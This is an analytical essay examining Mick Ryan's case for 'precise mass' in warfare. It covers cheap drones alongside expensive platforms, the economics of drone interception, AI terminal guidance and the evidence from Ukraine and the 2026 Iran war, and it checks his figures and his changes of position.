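# Mick Ryan on precise mass, cheap autonomous systems and defence industrial capacity

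## Mick Ryan and the idea of precise mass

Mick Ryan is a retired Australian Army major general who writes about what armed forces should learn from current wars. He argues that Western militaries need very large numbers of cheap drones and other autonomous systems alongside a smaller number of expensive aircraft, ships and missiles. He also wants a defence industry that can build the cheap systems quickly and keep changing them as the enemy adapts. Most of his evidence comes from Ukraine, which has fought Russia's full-scale invasion since February 2022, and from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026.

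For roughly half a century, accurate weapons were so expensive that militaries could afford few of them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that this is no longer true. He uses the term "precise mass" for accurate weapons cheap enough to use in very large numbers. Ryan accepts this claim and concentrates on why Western forces have done so little in response after watching the change happen in Ukraine.

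### Ryan's background and interests

Ryan spent 35 years in the army and commanded at levels from platoon to brigade, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct fellow. He is also Senior Fellow for Military Studies at the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney. His Lowy biography, *Major General (Ret'd) Mick Ryan AM*, lists deployments to East Timor, Iraq and southern Afghanistan, and work as a strategist on the US Joint Staff in the Pentagon. He retired on 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion of Ukraine began, though CSIS says he transferred to the Army Reserve. His book *War Transformed* came out the same month.

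His time in command therefore predates the kind of war he now writes about, which he knows from study and travel. Ryan (2026), in *Return to Ukraine*, reports on his seventh research visit to the country, five days of meetings and briefings in Kyiv from 30 October to 3 November. He doesn't name many of the people he met, and Ukrainians who depend on Western help have an obvious interest in what a sympathetic foreign analyst writes. Still, some of what he reports weakens his own earlier argument. In *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions*, published by the Lowy Institute in June 2026, he had presented Ukraine's interceptor drones, cheap drones that destroy other drones in flight, as the model answer to Russian attacks. In November he reported that many were no longer fast enough to catch Russia's newer jet-powered drones.

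Ryan also has a commercial interest in the subject. The Lowy Institute discloses that he is a consultant to "a number of defence and security companies", including the American drone maker Skydio, in a note below his article urging the Australian Army to adopt drones faster. In that article, he calls for drone platoons in combat units, a drone unit for each brigade, and the conversion of a reserve brigade to autonomous warfare. Drone companies would gain from all three. Other writers can check most of his evidence, so his commercial interest matters most when he recommends purchases.

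### The basic terms

An exquisite platform is a highly capable, expensive weapon system that a military buys in small numbers. Ryan's example in the Lowy paper is the Triton, a large maritime surveillance drone that Australia buys from overseas. An attritable system, such as a small commercial drone from the Chinese firm DJI, costs so little that a commander can accept losing it in combat, even when it is reusable. An uncrewed system is any vehicle with no person aboard, such as the Iranian Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone that flies a long distance and destroys itself on its target. A person may steer an uncrewed system remotely, but if it carries out some or all of its task without anyone steering it, it is also an autonomous system.

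These terms can overlap. The Triton, for example, is both uncrewed and exquisite. *Empowering the Edge*, a 2024 paper by Ryan and the retired US Air Force lieutenant general Clint Hinote, puts DJI drones at the cheap end of the range, the Shahed in the middle, and the Reaper and Global Hawk, two large American drones, at the expensive end. A military that replaces its pilots with remote operators can still have too few aircraft to risk losing any.

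### How precision became cheap

Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) note in *Stealth and Scale* that fewer than a fifth of bombs in the Second World War fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. An air force had to send many bombers to be sure of destroying a factory. In the late 1970s, the United States set out to use accuracy to offset the Soviet army's larger numbers in Europe. It linked the satellites and reconnaissance aircraft that found targets with the aircraft and submarines that carried guided missiles and bombs within range. The Soviets called this combination a reconnaissance strike complex. In 1991, an American-led coalition used it to rout the Iraqi army with fewer than 200 American deaths.

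Few other countries could copy this. They needed all of the technologies together, since a guided bomb is of little use to a force that cannot find the target. Much of the equipment was highly sophisticated, and its cost led even the United States to accept a smaller military. The system also required highly trained people and a doctrine for using it, which many armed forces lacked.

Horowitz and Schwartz measured the American lead with a dataset that scores countries on eight technologies, from ballistic missiles to satellites, by features such as range, payload and speed. The United States has held a strong advantage since at least the late 1980s, and their statistical analysis suggests that the size of the gap discouraged some rivals from competing in kind. The dataset is good evidence for the old scarcity, but it scores how sophisticated a country's weapons are and leaves out how many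 it has. Horowitz and Schwartz therefore use case studies to examine cheap weapons in large numbers.

On their account, the parts became cheaper and easier to obtain. Manufacturing improved, knowledge of precision guidance spread, and armed groups as well as states gained access to commercial satellites. Advances in autonomy and artificial intelligence reduced the work left to human operators. The Houthis in Yemen can now attack ships in the Red Sea with Shaheds, or with versions they produce themselves, without owning a satellite or a modern air force. Ukraine, whose economy ranked 57th in the world, could produce four million drones a year by late 2024 and was reportedly losing ten thousand a month. Horowitz and Schwartz compare that capacity with the roughly 300,000 military aircraft that the United States built during the Second World War. The comparison counts a quadcopter and a heavy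 bomber as one aircraft each, so it does not measure the weight of explosive they can deliver.

Cheap parts do much less to reduce the need for trained people and sound doctrine, which Ryan writes a great deal about and Horowitz and Schwartz say little about. A cheap weapon also loses precision once the enemy starts jamming it. Hinote and Ryan describe how Russian electronic warfare units cut the links between Ukrainian drones and their operators and degraded Ukraine's guided weapons. Designers can harden a drone against jamming, but this adds cost and weight, which are hardest to accommodate in the cheapest models. If each round of jamming leads designers to add a component, the drone's price gradually rises towards that of more expensive models.

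Horowitz regards the Iran war as confirmation of the idea of precise mass, which he and Kahn define in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* (2026) as "the high-volume use of low-cost, increasingly autonomous systems with high-accuracy guidance". He does not expect such systems to replace submarines and stealthy aircraft, which he and Schwartz think can survive because they are hard to find. Horowitz was the US deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024. During that time the Pentagon launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems, which he and Schwartz later called "an excellent start".

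When Ryan turns to defence against drones in his Lowy Institute paper, he credits Horowitz with proposing "the collapse of the binary between mass and precision" and says that the shift is most visible in counter-drone warfare. In December 2024 Horowitz and Schwartz presented precise mass mainly as an advantage for attackers, with the defender often spending more. Ryan shifts the emphasis to defence, claiming that Ukraine was by then already using cheap, accurate, numerous weapons to protect itself.

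### Ryan's argument from 2022 to 2026

Ryan began to make his case in *War Transformed*, which he finished only months before the invasion of Ukraine. Its main thesis is about people. In the introduction, also published separately as *People in Future Competition*, he calls technology "largely a level playing field", because the major powers and even middle-sized countries can get similar equipment. He concludes that new ideas, new institutions and well-educated people will decide who wins.

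The book already contains two elements of the later argument. The Air University Press review lists seven trends that Ryan expects in future warfare, including "new forms of mass". Another review, Engelsberg Ideas' *The future of war*, quotes his call for mobilisation strategies that "develop technologies and build large quantities of them". The early date counts in his favour as a forecast, but it also means that he came to the evidence from Ukraine with a view already formed. In the Lowy paper, he himself warns that military institutions look for what they expect to find and stop looking once they have found it.

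*Empowering the Edge* followed in February 2024 from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that both Hinote and Ryan advise. It added the argument that Western forces have spent more and more on protecting crews for ever smaller gains, until their equipment became so valuable that commanders hesitate to use it in battle. Rivals meanwhile developed cheaper weapons that can destroy it. Uncrewed systems, they argue, let commanders take risks again and force the enemy either to fire expensive weapons at cheap drones or to hold fire and take the damage.

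Hinote and Ryan thought drones would transform war only as part of a "transformative trinity", with digital command systems that reach down to small units and with networks that join civilian and military sensors. They conceded that attackers had the advantage at the time, and that Western forces had been slow to field defences against drones.

Ryan's next report for SCSP, *Adaptation War* (2025), moved the emphasis from equipment to learning. He found that Ukraine and Russia had both "learned to learn more quickly" and were passing lessons into their forces and factories with increasing speed. He treated Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as a bloc that shares such lessons but has internal limits that other countries could exploit.

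The Lowy paper directed this argument at Western institutions, particularly Australia's. It came out on 3 June 2026, alongside the Lowy Institute's news release *Choosing not to learn* (2026). Ryan borrows a distinction from the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. Single-loop learning corrects errors within an existing framework, while double-loop learning questions the framework itself. An army that fits a few drones into an unchanged plan is doing single-loop learning. Asking whether it still needs the same units and weapons would be double-loop learning, which Ryan thinks military institutions resist.

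He also argues that large numbers of drones are not enough. Ukrainian drone units often update their software daily and change their tactics every week or two, whereas Western procurement takes years. A large stockpile bought in peacetime could soon be out of date, which is partly why Ryan wants local factories that can keep revising the design. His recommendations include changes in military culture and promotion, the use of AI for learning, faster drone development and acquisition reform. He insists that the failure "is not a resource problem", which is hard to reconcile with some of his own evidence. He says that cost-cutting has reduced the Australian Army's funding for innovation, and that, because of inflation, each dollar Australia spends on defence buys over seven per cent less than it did in 2020.

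Ryan (2026) proposes a remedy in *Fast Following*, the most recent of the main texts, which CSIS published on 29 October. He argues that militaries should make a deliberate practice of copying others' proven innovations, improving them and fielding them quickly. He opens his introduction to the report with LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone derived from the Shahed-136, which US forces used against Iran on the first day of the war. The example complicates the charge he made in June, since it shows the United States copying an adversary's weapon and using it in combat.

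### The points in dispute

Ryan, Horowitz and Schwartz all want a force that contains both cheap and expensive systems, but that leaves open how much of each to buy. Preble, Cooper and Marlowe (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Precise Mass*, a podcast discussion of Horowitz and Schwartz's article, asked what mix would be best and whether it was time for cheap uncrewed systems to replace larger crewed platforms. Another dispute is whether stopping a cheap drone still costs the defender more than launching it costs the attacker, now that Ukraine has cheap interceptors and Russia has faster drones. Even if Ryan is right about the mix and the cost, his proposal depends on whether Western industry, and programmes such as Replicator, can deliver cheap systems in the numbers he has in mind and revise them quickly enough to keep up with the fighting.

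## Cheap drones and expensive platforms in one force

Ryan's force design starts with who controls the equipment. Armies have never had enough fighter aircraft, artillery batteries or reconnaissance aircraft to give every front-line unit its own, so senior headquarters have controlled and rationed them. Hinote and Ryan argued in February 2024 that cheap drones end this scarcity. They proposed giving "large numbers of cheap, good-enough systems" to the leaders of front-line units, who could scout and strike with them at once and accept the losses. They would back these up with better but scarcer equipment, some of it crewed and some not, including a handful of exquisite platforms.

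A force keeps its more capable systems because no single design suits every mission. Some tasks need more speed, more endurance or better sensors, and each improvement raises the price and cuts the number a military can afford. Range involves a similar trade-off. Hinote and Ryan note that many short-range drones may cost as much and perform as well as a few long-range ones, but the short-range drones may have to take off from the territory of a partner who could refuse. The long-range ones may need crewed tankers to refuel them close to the enemy.

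Ryan's June 2026 paper for the Lowy Institute keeps the same basic design, with "some large, exquisite systems" beside masses of cheaper autonomous aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles. Neither paper gives a ratio of one to the other. Australia plans to put eight per cent of its capability investment into targeting and long-range strike over the decade to 2034. Ryan objects that the plan favours small numbers of sophisticated weapons, but he doesn't say how much of the money he would move.

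Ryan comes closest to giving a ratio in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*. After a visit in October 2025, he reported that nearly every Ukrainian brigade had one or two drone battalions and still kept three to five infantry battalions. Ukraine had arrived at this mix after three and a half years of fighting on land, while short of soldiers. The figures leave out the aircraft and air defences that brigades do not own, which include most of the expensive platforms.

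### Why drones need a network

Hinote and Ryan think drones alone will not transform war because they work as part of a "transformative trinity" with shared sensor networks and digital command. Drones supply much of the imagery for the networks, and digital command delivers the result to people who previously had to wait for headquarters to pass it down.

In Ukraine's Delta system, for example, anyone with the app and a connection can add an enemy unit's position to a live map that other units see. Another Ukrainian system, GIS Arta, runs mostly on Android phones. It checks a reported target, sets out options according to the commander's priorities and suggests how to attack. A drone crew that spots a vehicle can therefore pass the target to whichever nearby unit has a suitable weapon, such as another drone or a howitzer. Hinote and Ryan put the time from detection to attack at three to five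 minutes. That figure comes from a study of the war's first five months, before FPV drones were common, when drones mainly found targets for artillery. An article in War on the Rocks that endorses their argument likewise calls unarmed drones and artillery the dominant pairing in Ukraine.

Faster information is of little use if a junior officer must still ask permission to act on it. Hinote and Ryan want senior commanders to set the aim, plan the wider operation and leave local decisions to the people on the spot, who may lose contact with headquarters anyway. They doubt the US military is ready for this. They write that many American leaders do not really believe in delegating decisions, whatever they say in public.

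Later events give the network argument some support. Ukraine made Delta mandatory for all units in August 2025. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the war, credits Delta and a new corps structure with better Ukrainian planning in *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). Ukraine also benefited when SpaceX blocked Russian users of its Starlink satellite internet, although the institute does not regard this as the main cause of Ukraine's gains. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can isolate the network's contribution.

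### The operator limit

A force can buy drones faster than it can train people to fly them. In 2024 an FPV drone needed at least one operator, and often more. Hinote and Ryan called this arrangement expensive, hard to staff and "tactically vulnerable". The fighting has since shown that operators are vulnerable. Ryan reported in November 2025 that Russia's Rubicon drone units had made Ukrainian drone control centres their main target. By then Ukraine had begun a campaign to kill Rubicon's operators, and the Institute for the Study of War says this greatly reduced Rubicon's effectiveness by early 2026. Rapid expansion probably also lowered the quality of Rubicon's recruits and training.

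Swarming would loosen the limit by letting one person direct many drones, with software coordinating them. A few drones in a swarm could carry costly sensors, while most would carry munitions and some would be decoys. An enemy who shot down one or two would gain little. Hinote and Ryan said that battlefield swarming was at an early stage and recommended that the Pentagon experiment with it.

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with only ground robots and FPV drones. Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, noted that the machines were remote-controlled and still required many people.

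The AI guidance now on some Ukrainian drones solves a smaller problem, which is that jamming usually cuts the link between drone and pilot near the target, where the jammers are. According to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, the Ukrainian guidance module TFL-1 takes over for the final 400 to 500 metres. With similar software from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, the pilot picks the target through the camera and the drone completes the flight. Each drone still needs a pilot for most of its flight.

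Ryan writes in his Lowy paper that AI guidance has raised the strike effectiveness of Ukrainian FPV drones from 30–50 per cent to 80 per cent. In the Australian Naval Institute's reprint, *The military learning deficit in the West*, the endnote that seems to belong to this claim cites an article by Bendett and Kirichenko that does not contain the figure. The figure does appear in another Kirichenko article, *Artificial Intelligence's Growing Role in Modern Warfare*, published by War Room in August 2025, which Ryan cites nearby for a different fact. Kirichenko wrote there that AI had "already boosted" accuracy from 30–50 per cent to around 80.

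The same numbers appear in an earlier Reuters report, published by The Christian Science Monitor in November 2024 as *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. In it, a Ukrainian official said that jamming had cut the hit rate of most FPV units to 30–50 per cent, and to as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. The official predicted that drones with AI could reach about 80 per cent. Writers repeating one another seem to have turned this forecast into a reported result.

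Other evidence does suggest a real improvement. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, but it counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success. The maker of TFL-1 told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, in September 2025 that its module made strikes two to four times as effective and added 10 per cent to the cost. Manufacturers have a reason to report good results, and NORDA's chief operating officer admitted that crews could not always confirm strikes visually. None of this evidence supports an average success rate of 80 per cent across Ukraine's drone force.

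Even if the Lowy figure were right, the same number of flights would produce only 1.6 to 2.7 times as many hits. A pilot who could direct ten drones at once would make ten times as many flights. Ryan's case for mass therefore depends much more on swarming than on the guidance Ukraine has already fielded.

### How much of the old force to keep

David Petraeus, a retired American general, and Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, favour a wholesale overhaul of Western forces. The best argument for this is that the old formations depend on concentration. An armoured brigade wins by gathering tanks, infantry, engineers and artillery in one place and striking before the enemy can respond. Can Kasapoglu, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, argues that drones, satellites and electronic sensors have made that kind of surprise much harder. By late 2025 vehicles could barely move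 within 15 kilometres of the Ukrainian front, and infantry walked 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. If future wars look like this, adding a drone company to an armoured brigade means spending money to preserve a way of fighting that no longer works.

Ryan accepts some of this. He and Hinote expected that uncrewed systems might outnumber people in military institutions within a decade, which could change those institutions fundamentally. But he resists the conclusion that the older arms are obsolete. The idea of the "death of the tank" is false, according to the summary of his July 2026 interview with Stepanenko (2026), *‘Less Arrogance and a Little More Humility’*. Ukrainian crews still use American Bradley armoured vehicles to deliver and evacuate infantry at the front, as The Kyiv Independent has reported, because the armour is worth having even where FPV drones make every trip dangerous.

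Justin Bronk and Jack Watling, of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, go further in defence of the older arms. In 2024 they treated drones as a supplement that still depends on artillery, electronic warfare and air defence. Watling's later RUSI paper, *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (October 2025), draws on fieldwork with three assault units, two drone regiments and two brigades that were testing new equipment. He describes attacks that wear down the enemy, pin them in place, suppress them, and then close in and clear the ground. According to a summary by UNITED24 Media, drones and artillery wear down the enemy and FPV drones pin them. Artillery begins the suppression, infantry and ground robots assault, and heavy armour helps to clear what remains.

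Watling's account of Russian attacks, which Ryan uses in the Lowy paper, explains why the combination matters. Russian infantry hold Ukrainian troops in position while drones, artillery and mines make it dangerous to move. Aircraft then drop glide bombs on the positions, so staying is dangerous too. Without the glide bombs, the Ukrainians could dig in and wait.

Counts of drone strikes can overstate what drones achieve on their own. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports Ukrainian estimates that drones account for up to 80 per cent of the Russian targets hit. But a vehicle that a drone destroys may have been stuck in a minefield at the time, and the count leaves out the mines' contribution. Ryan warned in November 2025 that much of the data comes from drone units, which are always looking for more resources.

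In that CSIS paper, Ryan's view was close to Watling's. Ukraine "is not a drone war", he wrote, and drones extend the work of soldiers, tanks and artillery without replacing them. He also wondered whether defences would catch up and prevent drones from ever dominating again as they had earlier in the war. By June 2026 he was criticising armies that failed to treat drones as "the decisive element of a combined-arms team". The two statements are compatible, since a decisive arm can still need the others, but they would lead a planner to spend money differently. Ryan does not explain the change of emphasis.

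### Ukraine's lessons in the Pacific

Planners who expect to fight in the Pacific object instead that cheap drones would be harder to use and supply there. Ukraine and Russia saturated a continuous land front with drones over more than three years, and they supplied their crews by road and rail. The dangerous strip on either side of the front line is now 15 to 25 kilometres deep. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. An ordinary FPV drone cannot cross it, and a drone that can is larger and more expensive. Ships or aircraft would also have to carry the drones, crews and spare parts to scattered islands within reach of Chinese missiles.

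The US Marine Corps has already made a choice of this kind, picking two munitions that cost far more than ordinary FPV quadcopters. One is the Rogue-1, a drone that circles until its operator finds a target. A cheap drone is of little use if it cannot reach the enemy, and Small Wars Journal explains the decision partly by where the Marines plan to operate and how they would supply themselves there.

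Some lessons from Ukraine could apply elsewhere despite differences in geography. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* accepts that Ukraine's experience could transfer to Korea, where both sides have fortified a largely static front for decades. The Institute for the Study of War's *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* says some lessons would apply directly to Taiwan, because a successful invasion would end in ground combat. Other lessons would need major adaptation.

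Ryan has changed his position on how far Ukraine's lessons apply elsewhere. In an August 2025 article that Low (2025) reposted, he wrote that wars "do not always provide a direct template" and proposed filtering Ukraine's lessons through the geography, politics, infrastructure and culture of each theatre. His report for SCSP that year recommended an Indo-Pacific centre, modelled on NATO's, to do this work. In November he asked whether anyone could reproduce Ukraine's drone saturation in the "noncontiguous Pacific theatre", and if so how quickly. The Lowy paper of June 2026 is much more confident. It says that the lessons of modern wars are "directly applicable" to the conflicts Australia might face, and it calls using Ukraine's peculiarities as an excuse "learned helplessness". It does not answer Ryan's November question about drone saturation in the Pacific.

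Ryan also changed his view of whether the United States was learning from Ukraine. In his 2025 paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre*, he praised Japan, Taiwan and the United States for their proactive approach to Ukraine's lessons. A year later he counted the United States among those that had failed to learn them.

The Black Sea is a more promising comparison for the Pacific than the trenches, and Pacific countries must learn from it, according to the summary of Ryan's July 2026 interview. Ukraine used naval drones to reopen trade routes in the western Black Sea and keep important ports working. But it operated from its own coast, in a sea far smaller than the western Pacific. The campaign is a stronger argument for buying naval drones and long-range weapons for the Pacific than for buying large numbers of FPV drones.

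### The drone-led assault

In the Lowy paper, Ryan's main evidence for a force built around drones is an attack by Ukraine's 1st Assault Regiment. Its commander, Dmytro Filatov, described two battalions advancing 10 to 12 kilometres through Russian lines. Each attack began with 200 to 300 drones searching the chosen area for targets before any troops moved. When the troops followed, artillery and large bomber drones targeted Russian soldiers who stayed in their positions, and FPV drones chased those who ran. Teams with counter-drone equipment protected the advance. Smaller units made diversionary attacks, destroyed reconnaissance equipment and surrounded Russian outposts.

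The regiment's organisation suggests that drones did not do this alone. It is the size of a brigade, and besides its drone battalion it has two assault battalions, an artillery battalion, and companies of tanks, engineers, mortars and electronic warfare troops. The attack follows Watling's sequence quite closely. It also shows why the operator limit matters, since the opening wave would need 200 to 300 pilots if all the drones flew at once with one pilot each. Ryan describes the drones as "swarming", but does not indicate that software coordinated them.

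His account rests on one commander's story, taken from a single newsletter by Stefan Korshak in March 2026. It includes no loss figures for either side and no count of similar attacks that failed. The Institute for the Study of War offers some support from geolocated footage and other reporting. It found that Ukraine was using armoured vehicles in attacks more often than at any time since 2023, and that one attack in March 2026 took them 19 kilometres behind earlier Russian positions. The institute had thought this impossible in 2025. An army that had scrapped its armour on the evidence of that year would have been unable to make such attacks months later.

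Other conditions helped the advance. Ukraine had destroyed at least 77 Russian air defence missile systems and 23 radar stations during 2025, and its drones were hitting supply trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Russia was reportedly losing soldiers faster than it recruited them. Even so, the institute judged in May 2026 that neither side could yet manoeuvre on a scale that would decide a campaign. The advance of 10 to 12 kilometres was shorter than the depth of the zone that drones make dangerous. It shows that a mixed force can break into such a zone, but not that it can achieve the "more assured offensive manoeuvre" that Ryan infers.

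### The exercise in Germany

In April and May 2026, Ukraine's 412th Brigade, a drone unit, defeated a US armoured brigade in a training exercise in Germany. Ryan warned that an Australian force sent into its own region would probably "suffer the same fate" unless the army acted quickly. He wrote that Australian training still used very few drones and had no ranges that reproduced a constant, layered drone threat. He wanted soldiers to learn drone and counter-drone skills to the same standard as weapons handling.

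How well the exercise tests force design depends heavily on its rules. Nobody fires live weapons at the other side, so umpires or simulators must decide which drones got through and what they destroyed. If the rules count every drone that reaches a tank as a kill, the drone force will look stronger than it would in Ukraine, where armoured vehicles can survive hits. The exercise may also have limited jamming. Hinote and Ryan asked in 2024 for commanders to have more freedom to use GPS jammers and electronic warfare in training at home. If similar limits applied in Germany, the Americans went without one of the main defences against drones.

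Some features of training have the opposite effect. Drone crews in an exercise do not fear the artillery and glide bombs used against them in Ukraine, though armoured crews are also spared the exhaustion and casualties of weeks under observation. The Ukrainian brigade had also fought a real war with these weapons, and an American brigade with the same drones but without that experience might not have matched it. The comparison would be fairer if the exercise were repeated after the Americans had received counter-drone equipment and had several months to practise with it.

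The defeat is good evidence that an armoured brigade can be badly unprepared for an experienced drone force. It doesn't show that armour is obsolete, because the brigade the Ukrainians faced did not combine armour with drones on the scale of the 1st Assault Regiment. The exercise was also held on land in Germany, so it didn't test whether a force could carry thousands of drones across an ocean and keep them supplied. Australia would have to do that before it could fight in the way Ryan recommends.

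## The cost of attack and the cost of defence

An Australian force that reached a Pacific island with thousands of drones would also have to defend itself against the enemy's drones. In 2024, Hinote and Ryan described the dilemma it would face. It could fire missiles that cost far more than the drones, knowing that more waves would follow, or save the missiles and accept the damage. They thought Western militaries had been "on the wrong side" of such exchanges for years.

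They wanted the next generation of defences to cost about as much as the drones they stop, or less. They guessed that this would take some mixture of jamming, guns, cheap interceptor drones and frequent movement.

### The mission-cost test

Hinote and Ryan also proposed that Pentagon officials, when deciding what to buy, compare the "fully-burdened cost of mission achievement" with the cost that the mission imposes on the enemy. The fully burdened cost of an air defence missile, for example, includes a share of the cost of the radar, the launcher and the crew's training. An official choosing an attack drone would count every drone needed to destroy a target, including those the enemy would shoot down, and compare the total cost with what the enemy would lose or spend on defence. An official choosing a defence would make the same comparison from the defender's side. They wrote that the result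 should drive the decision in most cases.

The test depends on what a weapon achieves as well as its price, so a very cheap drone can fail if it seldom reaches its target, and an expensive missile can pass if it protects something valuable.

### One hundred Shaheds

In his June 2026 paper for the Lowy Institute, Ryan puts the cost of a Shahed drone at as little as $35,000. By his figures, an interceptor missile for Patriot, an American air defence system, costs over $3 million, and a round for NASAMS, a shorter-range system, costs slightly over $1 million. He puts the cost of a Ukrainian interceptor drone at $1,000 to $5,000.

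At these prices, 100 Shaheds cost Russia $3.5 million. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spent on it, so a ratio above 1 means the defender pays more. The defender's total cost is the number of targets multiplied by the price of a shot, divided by the chance that a shot succeeds. If interceptor drones succeed 70 per cent of the time, each kill takes about 1.4 launches, so using a $5,000 model costs about $7,100 per Shahed.

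Ryan puts the success rate of interceptor drones at about 70 per cent in late 2024 and over 90 per cent in March 2026. He gives no rate for the missiles, so the table uses an assumed rate of 100 per cent.

| Defender's weapon | Success rate used | Cost of destroying 100 Shaheds | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | 100% (assumed) | $300 million | 86 |
| NASAMS round | 100% (assumed) | $100 million | 29 |
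| Interceptor drone | 70% | $143,000–714,000 | 0.04–0.20 |
| Interceptor drone | 90% | $111,000–556,000 | 0.03–0.16 |

The missile figures are minimums. If a Patriot crew fired two missiles at each drone, the ratio would double to 171.

Ryan's claim that interceptor drones are cheaper than the Shaheds they destroy would hold even if his estimate of their success rate were much too high. Even the $5,000 model would cost less than the Shaheds it destroyed as long as more than one launch in seven succeeded.

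### What the sum leaves out

Interceptor drones need radars to find targets and crews to fly them. Robert Tollast's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* (RUSI, 25 November 2026) describes a race in Ukraine to find enough people for the interception teams. By November Russia was launching nearly 300 Shaheds a day, so Ukraine can spread the cost of radars and crews over many targets. Australia would pay for them whether or not anyone attacked, so its cost per interception could be much higher.

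Russia also sends decoys with its armed drones. If a decoy cost a tenth as much as a Shahed, a $5,000 interceptor would cost more than the decoy it destroyed.

The largest omission is the damage done by drones that get through. Suppose that crews have time for only one shot at each of the 100 Shaheds, and that each drone they miss does $1 million of damage. The interceptors cost at most $500,000 in total, and their success rate hardly affects which side spends less on weapons. But a fall in that rate from 90 to 70 per cent raises the damage from $10 million to $30 million.

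For the same reason, it can make sense to fire a $3 million missile at a $35,000 drone that is about to hit a power station. A defender can't do so every night because the missiles run out, a risk that the $3 million price doesn't include. Ukraine also needs its Patriots for ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones cannot stop. In August, Ryan (2026) wrote in *Building Strategic Depth, Longer Range Sanctions, Putin's Speech and North Korean Learning* that Russia was exploiting the shortage of advanced interceptors when it hit a shopping centre in President Zelenskyy's home town and killed at least 15 people.

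The mission-cost test also includes the attacker's cost for each drone that arrives. If Ukraine stops 70 per cent of Shaheds, whether with interceptor drones, machine guns, jamming or any other means, Russia has to launch more than three for each one that arrives, at a cost of about $117,000. If Ukraine stops 90 per cent, Russia has to launch ten, at a cost of $350,000.

### Ryan's claim and the Iran war

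In the Lowy Institute paper, Ryan argues that cheap interceptor drones "inverted the economics of air defence". He wants them to complement traditional air defences, and accuses Western militaries of continuing to invest mainly in small numbers of expensive systems after Ukraine showed them an alternative.

He treats the 2026 war with Iran as proof. According to Ryan, the US defense secretary had to tell Congress that American defences could not intercept all of Iran's Shahed-type drones, and Washington reportedly asked Ukraine for help. The first reported Pentagon inquiry about buying Ukrainian interceptors came only in March 2026. That month the United States also lost an E-3 Sentry airborne radar aircraft parked in the open at a Saudi base about 700 kilometres from Iran. Ryan thinks a 2023 attack on a similar Russian aircraft at an airbase near Minsk should have served as a warning.

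The admission to Congress proves little by itself, because no country, including Ukraine, stops every drone. The loss of the E-3 supports the case for shelters and dispersal at least as much as the case for interceptors. The request for Ukrainian help is better evidence, because it suggests that American forces lacked something Ukraine already had.

The war also used up expensive missiles. In October, Ryan wrote in *Vivaldi, FP-7 and the Long Winter Ahead* (2026) that the contest with Iran was absorbing interceptors that both Ukraine and Taiwan needed. This supports his case for a cheaper layer of defence more directly than the E-3 example does, since each Shahed that a cheap drone destroys can save a missile for a harder target.

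How slowly the West reacted depends on when Ukraine had cheap interceptors to copy. Ryan says Ukraine first demonstrated them "at operational scale" in late 2024. Tollast dates the first recorded kill by a Ukrainian interceptor drone to May 2025, seven months after tests of an interceptor called the Sting. Earlier kills may have gone unrecorded, but it is hard to see how interceptors could have been defeating 70 per cent of Shaheds for months without leaving a record. Ryan's date fits the tests much better than widespread use.

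Ryan also says that more than 18 months passed between the demonstration and the Pentagon's inquiry. By his own dates the gap was 15 to 17 months, and the inquiry came ten months after the first recorded kill. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the United States had had about nine months to learn from that kill, not the two years Ryan claims. Nine months is a short time to buy a new weapon, train crews and connect it to radars across the Middle East. But Hinote and Ryan had named cheap interceptor drones as a likely answer in February 2024, so the Pentagon could have begun its own experiments long before Ukraine proved that they worked.

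### What the success rates measure

Ryan's figure of over 90 per cent for March 2026 seems to conflict with another of Tollast's, that interceptor drones brought down 150 of the 800 drones (about 19 per cent) in a single Russian salvo in September 2025. The two figures probably have different denominators, which would explain most of the gap, rather than six months of improvement.

Tollast counts the whole salvo in the denominator, including decoys and drones that relayed radio signals. Guns, helicopters, fighter jets and light aircraft destroyed many of the targets that interceptors did not, and interceptor crews may not have had a chance to attack those. If the crews launched 167 interceptors and 150 hit, 90 per cent of their launches succeeded, even though they destroyed only 19 per cent of the salvo.

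Ryan does not say what his 90 per cent is a share of. It could be the share of launches that hit, the share of targets that crews destroyed after one or more attempts, or the share of all Shaheds that Ukraine stopped by any method. Only the share of launches that hit belongs in the table above. Calculating what Russia pays for each drone that arrives requires the share of all incoming drones that Ukraine stops.

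His earlier figure is also uncertain. *The West's military malaise*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay that makes much the same argument, says that interceptors costing $3,000 to $5,000 "can now take down 70 per cent" of Shaheds. The essay looks back on four years of war in Ukraine, so "now" means about 2026, more than a year after the date Ryan gives for the same rate.

### The jet drones

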